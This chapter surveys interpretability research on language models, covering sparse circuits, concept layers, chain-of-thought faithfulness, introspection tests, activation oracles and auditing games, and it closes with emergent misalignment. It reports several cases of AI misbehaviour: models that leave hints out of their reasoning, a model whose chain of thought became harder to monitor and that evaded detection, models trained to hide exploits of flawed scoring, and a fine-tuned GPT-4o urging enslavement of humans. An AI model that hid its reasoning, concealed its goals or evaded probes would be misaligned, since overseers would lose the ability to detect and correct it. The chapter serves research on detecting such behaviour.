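The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between two ways to continue a line of code. They gave every node a switch that, when off, holds the node at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. In a second round of training, they changed only the switches, looking for the fewest nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. Adolfi and colleagues' results suggest that no fast method can guarantee the smallest circuit, so the circuits this search finds are small but may not be the smallest possible.

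Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model. Both kinds of model had the same loss on Python code in general. This makes the comparison fair, since a worse model might have simpler circuits only because it does less. Switching off the circuit and leaving the rest of the network running made the model do very badly on the task.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

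In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for an opening mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention channel uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string.
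3. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This explains both what the model copies from the opening mark and why it attends to that mark, which attribution graphs leave out. But the explanation covers only this task. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and 32 of these are outside the explanation but can affect what the model does with other code. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across all the training data.

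The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether to close one square bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If each bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat a long nested list as a simple one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment made the model close two brackets when it should have closed one.

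The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and Qwen3-32B has roughly a thousand times as many.

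Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and then look for the same patterns in larger models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A bridged model for a narrow subject such as deception might be affordable. But they accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit any method of this kind.

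### Whether the circuits are the model's own

A small circuit that does the task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories, and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that does an absurd task. After text such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible task of predicting "he" or "she" took about 10. Switching nodes off changes what the remaining ones do, so a search through enough combinations can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

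Another task was to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In all the examples used for the search, one name was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in those cases, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have used a method that the full model doesn't rely on.

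Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for "he" or "she" would then have needed around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for their bracket circuit because they tested the prediction on the complete model.

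Researchers can also avoid searching for circuits altogether and study one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to pick out such tokens. To test the program on new text, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. These are the shares of nonzero weights that reliably passed:

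| Model | Kind | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | Sparse | 15% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model of the same design | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Ordinary | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still failed. Some of these have almost no measurable effect, but even in the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. A passing program also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it does.

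### Concepts named before training

Designers can also decide in advance which concepts a model should use. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models often lose accuracy, because the list may leave out information the task needs. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes how to insert such a layer into an already trained language model. In a credit-approval example, a user could reduce the influence of the concept "Politics" before the model decides.

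Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built concepts into a model from the start. Their company, Guide Labs, released the model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. An automatic system first sorted millions of documents into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a one-sentence description, and then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. The model has an ordinary stack of transformer layers, followed by a concept layer just before the final multiplication. The score for each possible token is an exact sum:

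score = contributions of the named concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "flour" is 5, with 3 from a concept for baking, 1.5 from one for shopping lists and 0.5 from the remainder. A user can tell, without running the model again, that removing the baking concept will lower the score to 2. An ordinary model has no such breakdown, and researchers who construct one afterwards have to test whether the model uses it.

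Steerling-8B learned to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. This makes it easier to measure how much a word in the prompt matters by hiding the word and checking how the output changes, because the model trained on text with many words hidden. Hiding a word from an ordinary model can give it input unlike any it trained on, so the change in its output may be misleading.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments, adding concepts lowered performance only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. This is a partial answer to the reply about language, although the model is much smaller than the leading ones and the company made the measurements itself.

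The trade-off is small largely because the concept layer makes up only 4% of the model. The other layers still have to identify baking as relevant from the text, and the sum doesn't show how they do it. The named concepts don't account for everything either. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but Guide Labs' notes for users of the code list an unknown part and a small correction as well. A concept may also contain more information than its name suggests, for instance if "sports" includes information about gender. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

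### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire says in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it believes it can engineer leading AI systems that people understand, though it accepts that nobody knows how much of their behaviour people can explain. The company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes doing this by monitoring what each piece of training text would teach a model and letting someone choose which lessons to keep.

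Training a model on many texts that solve arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate improves its arithmetic but also makes it always talk like a pirate. Before changing the weights, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how strongly such a text would push the model towards each feature. These features include arithmetic, pirate speech and incidental ones such as encouraging language. Someone could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. A language model with a written set of principles could make this kind of choice for every training text.

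Deleting the pirate direction from each update fails, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms work but have so far mostly shaped fairly simple behaviours. The method also depends on correct labels. Lindsey and colleagues at first mislabelled the "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a similar mistake with this method would remove the wrong lesson.

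### Learning to satisfy the tool

A more serious objection is that any training that uses an interpretability tool as a target can make the tool unreliable. Suppose a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, flags an answer as made up whenever one particular activation is above zero. If the model is penalised for each flagged answer, training could remove the penalty either by stopping the model from making things up or by moving the same information to a different activation. The second may take a smaller change to the weights, and the model would then still make things up without the probe detecting it.

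A participant in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* objected that the named concepts in Guide Labs' model might have no real effect on its decisions. This seems wrong, because each concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces the score. But training also rewards the model for matching the labels, and the model could match them while using the same concepts to carry other information, or while leaving important information in the remainder.

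Goodfire agrees that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way. In its work on reducing made-up answers, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change, and used the result as a reward. The model in training can therefore increase its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that this worked over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up answers in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the model might still learn to write false answers that the probe misses, and one success with made-up answers doesn't show that the method would work for a behaviour such as deception.

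Using a tool in training also makes it less useful as an independent check afterwards, much as an exam is less informative if the students have practised on its questions. Goodfire suggests a hypothetical solution, which is to train with tools that need little computation, such as sparse autoencoders, and save more computationally demanding ones for testing the finished model. If two tools each miss 10% of problems and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of problems get past both. But if both rely on the same assumption about how networks store information, and that assumption is wrong, they could miss the same 10%. Goodfire concedes that today's most successful tools do share such an assumption.

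## What models report about their own workings

Probes, sparse autoencoders and sparse training all take specialist work, but anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer. Anyone can also read the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. These reports may be wrong. Models learn to explain themselves from text that people wrote, so an explanation may describe how a person would do the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku describes adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, although it estimates the total and works out the last digit separately. Researchers therefore test such reports against something they already know, usually because they introduced it themselves.

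### Hints that models don't mention

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint presumably changed the answer. The researcher then checks whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints in a prompt could sway models that never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length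 isn't a sign that an explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

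These percentages depend on how the cases are judged. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers leave out most of the working anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

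If a model rarely mentions the hints that change its answers, the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that a hint had no effect. Suppose a hint changes 29% of answers, and the model never mentions a hint that made no difference. If the model mentions the hint in 25% of the changed answers, the chance that the hint changed an answer that doesn't mention it is still about 23%. If the model mentions the hint in 90% of the changed answers, that chance falls to about 4%.

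The rate counts only answers that a hint changed, so it doesn't show that most chains of thought are false. It also varies with the kind of hint. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model answers "yes" both to whether A is larger than B and to whether B is larger than A, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but they weren't entirely faithful.

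### Working that a model can't do without

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written reasoning by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. According to Young, an early study of Claude models found that the effect varied widely between tasks. If a model can choose the right answer without writing anything, its written reasoning may have little influence on its answer.

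On harder tasks, a model may have to write out its working, because its layers allow only a limited number of sequential steps before each token. It can copy the letter C from a hint well within that limit. But if a calculation takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and there is no shortcut, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, argued that written working can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't match every internal step, particularly when the behaviour takes a lot of planning.

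This is a good reason not to apply the 25% figure to long tasks, since following a hint is very easy. But the argument doesn't apply to harmful choices that take little thought. And a model that has to write something down may write it in a form people can't follow.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It avoided detection in some tests where OpenAI instructed it to.

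OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which would fit METR's argument. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes monitorability as significantly lower "across most output token lengths". The decline therefore isn't confined to short outputs, though a long output doesn't prove that the task required long reasoning.

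The argument also depends on the architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times. A model that ran 64 layers four times would have 256 layers' worth of steps before each token, so it could do more reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

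### Injected thoughts

A chain of thought is text that a model produces while working on a task. Whether a model can report on its activations is a separate question and hard to test, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

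Lindsey obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its residual stream and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing anything that could reveal the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

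Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded at best about 20% of the time, using the most effective of the many layers and injection strengths that Lindsey tried. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%, which is far below the 20% success rate.

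Lindsey tested whether the injected patterns simply made the model more inclined to answer "yes" by injecting them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. He also tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

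In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model called the answer an accident. When he injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the answer, it more often called the answer intentional and gave a reason for it. The model evidently based this judgment on its earlier activations, but it made up the reason.

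Other researchers have replicated the basic result and narrowed what it means. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role it had learned in later training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can often detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Much of this ability may therefore be general anomaly detection.

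Training can improve a model's reports about its own workings. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to name concepts injected into its activations, including "volcano", which wasn't used in that training. But naming one concept is much easier than describing a computation. A model that could always detect "bread" might still be unable to explain how it chose a rhyme, because that requires reporting which activations affected which others.

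### From activations to sentences

Researchers can also train a second model to read the first one's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made a copy of a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each list of activations, v. After the second layer, the program changes the oracle's own activations at that token, h, to:

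h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This adds v at the same overall size as h, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about hidden instructions given to the original model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

An oracle might answer correctly by reconstructing the text from the activations, without detecting anything about how the model processed it. The researchers therefore tested oracles on models with planted secrets. They used 20 models that another team had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The word wasn't in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't reveal it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability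 tool. But on one of three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that only had the model continue a text and didn't use its activations.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles still often make things up or give answers too vague to check. They suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% among the answers kept, but it gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. They also note that reading the chain of thought often gives the same insight.

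The question itself can give an oracle something to build a plausible answer around. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by having no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations, h, into a short text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations, giving ĥ. Training minimises:

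loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not reward text for being true or readable. To encourage readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalised the writer for drifting too far.

A false statement can help rebuild the activations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular set that the passage didn't mention. The claim was wrong, but it still pointed the second copy towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are common, and that broad themes are more reliable than specific details. Claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

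The best evidence for the method comes from explanations that led researchers to facts they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples and found them. In another case, Opus reported the correct answer, 491, even though a rigged calculator had returned 492. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

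Whether a model believes it is being tested is harder to check, because nobody can look up its belief. The researchers checked 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 out of 50 responses counted, and both came from conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of responses counted, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the percentage, as we would expect if the explanations reflect a real belief. But the researchers don't treat the percentages as measurements of how strongly a model believes it is being tested, and on one test the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly.

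### The part a model can put into words

Both translation methods can produce made-up content because they train a model to write. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to describe what neurons add, needs no second model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find the activations that a model could talk about, whether or not it does.

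The lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get one table of numbers for each layer, J (short for Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table). To read a list of activations, h, they compute:

scores = W × normalise(J × h)

Here W is the table the model uses in its final multiplication to score tokens. The highest-scoring words are the ones these activations make the model more likely to use, now or later.

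Averaging matters because a direction can affect a word's score for reasons specific to one text. If a direction raises the score for "boat" by about 2 in each of three texts, the average is about 2, and the lens treats the direction as a general tendency to talk about boats. If it raises the score by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two, the average is zero.

In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote nothing about the calculation, but as it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then the intermediate result, "nine", and then the answer, "seven". The last few layers showed only the next piece of the word it was copying.

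Each token has its own direction at each layer, and usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be built from a few of them the J-space. They split the pattern for a concept, such as a sport, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped in the pattern for a different item:

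| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the pattern inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers. They built the lens from effects on what the model writes, so some connection between the J-space and the model's writing was bound to appear. The remainder's weak effect is more informative, because the remainder makes up over 90% of the pattern and the researchers rescaled every change to the same size.

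Anthropic reports that models that can't use their J-space still write fluently and recall simple facts, but lose more complex abilities such as multi-step reasoning. The lens can identify only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider it an approximate and incomplete guide to what a model can report.

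Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that people are aware of information once the brain makes it widely available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their questions also influenced the J-space paper while Anthropic was writing it. That paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, and its result doesn't depend on the answer.

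A model can also use information without putting it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. It chose a word that fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The question changed how the model represented the text, so a correct answer about tense doesn't show that the model would have had the tense ready to report without being asked.

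## Whether inside knowledge predicts behaviour

An incomplete or partly wrong explanation of a network can still help its builders find an unnoticed problem, predict what a round of training will do, or repair a model that misbehaves. Researchers can test a method on tasks like these without first agreeing on what a feature is, and can check whether it does better than simpler methods, such as asking the model many questions.

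### Audits of models with planted secrets

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported on a game in which the model had learned to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and had then been trained to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found it. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

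Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI system as the auditor and gave it many more models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four ways, which made 56 models. Some learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used a milder or a stricter method to train every model not to confess to its behaviour.

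The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs for each model, every tool had 896 attempts:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
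| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They worked only when another model wrote a wide variety of prompts for them. When Haiku wrote the prompts itself, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

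Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. Five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stricter training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

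In one case, though, a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Using the autoencoder raised the number to 8, because features for regulation and for criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

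Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used activations helped the auditor find this. The auditor instead had the model write the user's messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so it had evidently learned what kind of user to expect. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

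Several failures came from the auditor rather than the tool. For the model that faked solutions, the autoencoder gave a good clue by showing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. Steering models towards honesty did harm, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor then investigated those faults.

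A more capable auditor might make better use of the internal tools, so these results don't show how much the tools could contribute. Three of the tools also read activations from only 50 general prompts, which might all be unrelated to a behaviour as specific as loyalty to one country. On the other hand, the planted behaviours may have been unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that short, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that develops throughout training could be spread much more widely through them.

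### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Builders often know what they want to detect, such as requests for help with a crime. The simplest method that uses a model's internals is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations and gives a positive result if the sum is above zero. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. A probe can also use the strengths of a few sparse autoencoder features instead of the raw activations. Many researchers expected this to work better on new kinds of text. A probe with access to thousands of activations can pick up coincidental patterns in its training examples, and one limited to a feature for crime should be less likely to do so.

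Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and measured it on another, because the best test result from many probes is partly luck. They did this first with autoencoder probes among the candidates and then without them.

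With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it made the average result slightly worse. The researchers then tested four harder conditions: very few examples, one answer much rarer than the other, some examples with the wrong label, and altered test text, such as a translation. The autoencoders gave no overall advantage in any of them. In a later post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong simple method for comparison.

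Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak (text meant to get a model to ignore its rules), and tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training examples. Linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit the training examples, while one on about 20 features fitted them but did noticeably worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

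A linear probe can succeed even if the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Suppose a harmful prompt raises each of 100 independent signals by a fifth of the amount that signal normally varies. One signal would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one 56% of the time, 20 signals added together would do so 74% of the time, and all 100 would do so 92% of the time. A probe that adds up all the signals would be a good detector, but its success wouldn't be evidence that the model itself combines them. Smith and colleagues consider this kind of explanation possible, but they also consider the alternative that the model has the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it.

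*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for the second possibility. The researchers built artificial data from features they had chosen, and their autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Smith and colleagues also found that linear probes for harmful intent did worse on an autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the reconstruction had lost some information about harmful intent. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations than from artificial data, but no one has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

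The autoencoders were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed from the features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm. They corrected this before the comparison, which probably made the linear probes look better. They think simpler methods could also have revealed the problem, given more time.

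After these and other negative results, the Google DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Both comparisons used labelled examples of something the researchers had already named. Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they need no labels, so a fairer test may be a case where builders have seen a model misbehave but don't know what has changed.

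### Insecure code and the "toxic persona"

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They expected the model to learn to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time. But it also wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, compared with none before the training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

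A model trained on insecure code didn't become malicious in this way if the users in the training examples had asked for a security flaw, for instance to use in a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content.

A simplified calculation shows how that could work. Suppose a model can write as either of two characters. The careful one writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time, and at first the malicious one has a probability of 1%. That probability would rise to 45% after one example of insecure code and 98% after two. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would write it, and the probability would stay at 1%. Training doesn't calculate odds like this, but it can lower the loss by making the model more like the malicious character, who would also express malicious views on subjects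 other than code, such as husbands and humanity.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and worked in four steps:

1. They ran the model on the same prompts before and after the harmful training, and recorded how active each feature was on average.
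2. They kept the 1,000 most interesting features among those whose activity had risen.
3. They steered the model with each of these features, by adding a multiple of its direction, d, to the activations, h, at every token: h′ = h + s × d. They looked for features that made the original model malicious when s was positive and made the retrained model behave better when s was negative.
4. They read the texts that activated the features that passed.

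Ten features stood out. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature alone separated all the misaligned models the team examined from the well-behaved ones. The effect also appeared after training on bad advice about health, law or car repair.

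Steering shows that the feature can affect the behaviour, but the feature doesn't explain the whole change. Different harmful datasets produced different mixtures of misconduct, and none of these matched the effect of any one feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later reported that the harmful training also weakens some features. The feature that weakened most is normally active at the start of every answer the model gives as an assistant. Restoring it brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% without making the answers incoherent.

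The finding isn't limited to OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. By steering single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for likely sources of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Showing that these stories produce the features would require training a model without them.

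The most promising result for builders is that a model's internal features may give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. They began to fail the test only when the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the same test but was more deceptive on other tests.

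The researchers knew which feature to watch only because they had already studied models that misbehaved openly. They also tried ranking features without this knowledge, using only the training examples, and the toxic persona still came in the top 100. Someone reading through those 100 might well have noticed it. But showing that a feature causes harm requires a test for that harm, and it isn't clear how to do this for a problem nobody has thought of. Wang and colleagues call their audit relatively straightforward, since the misconduct was known, frequent and easy to recognise, and the training that caused it was short.

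The model was easy to repair, and one method required no knowledge of its features. After 35 small training steps on correct code, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on correct code did.

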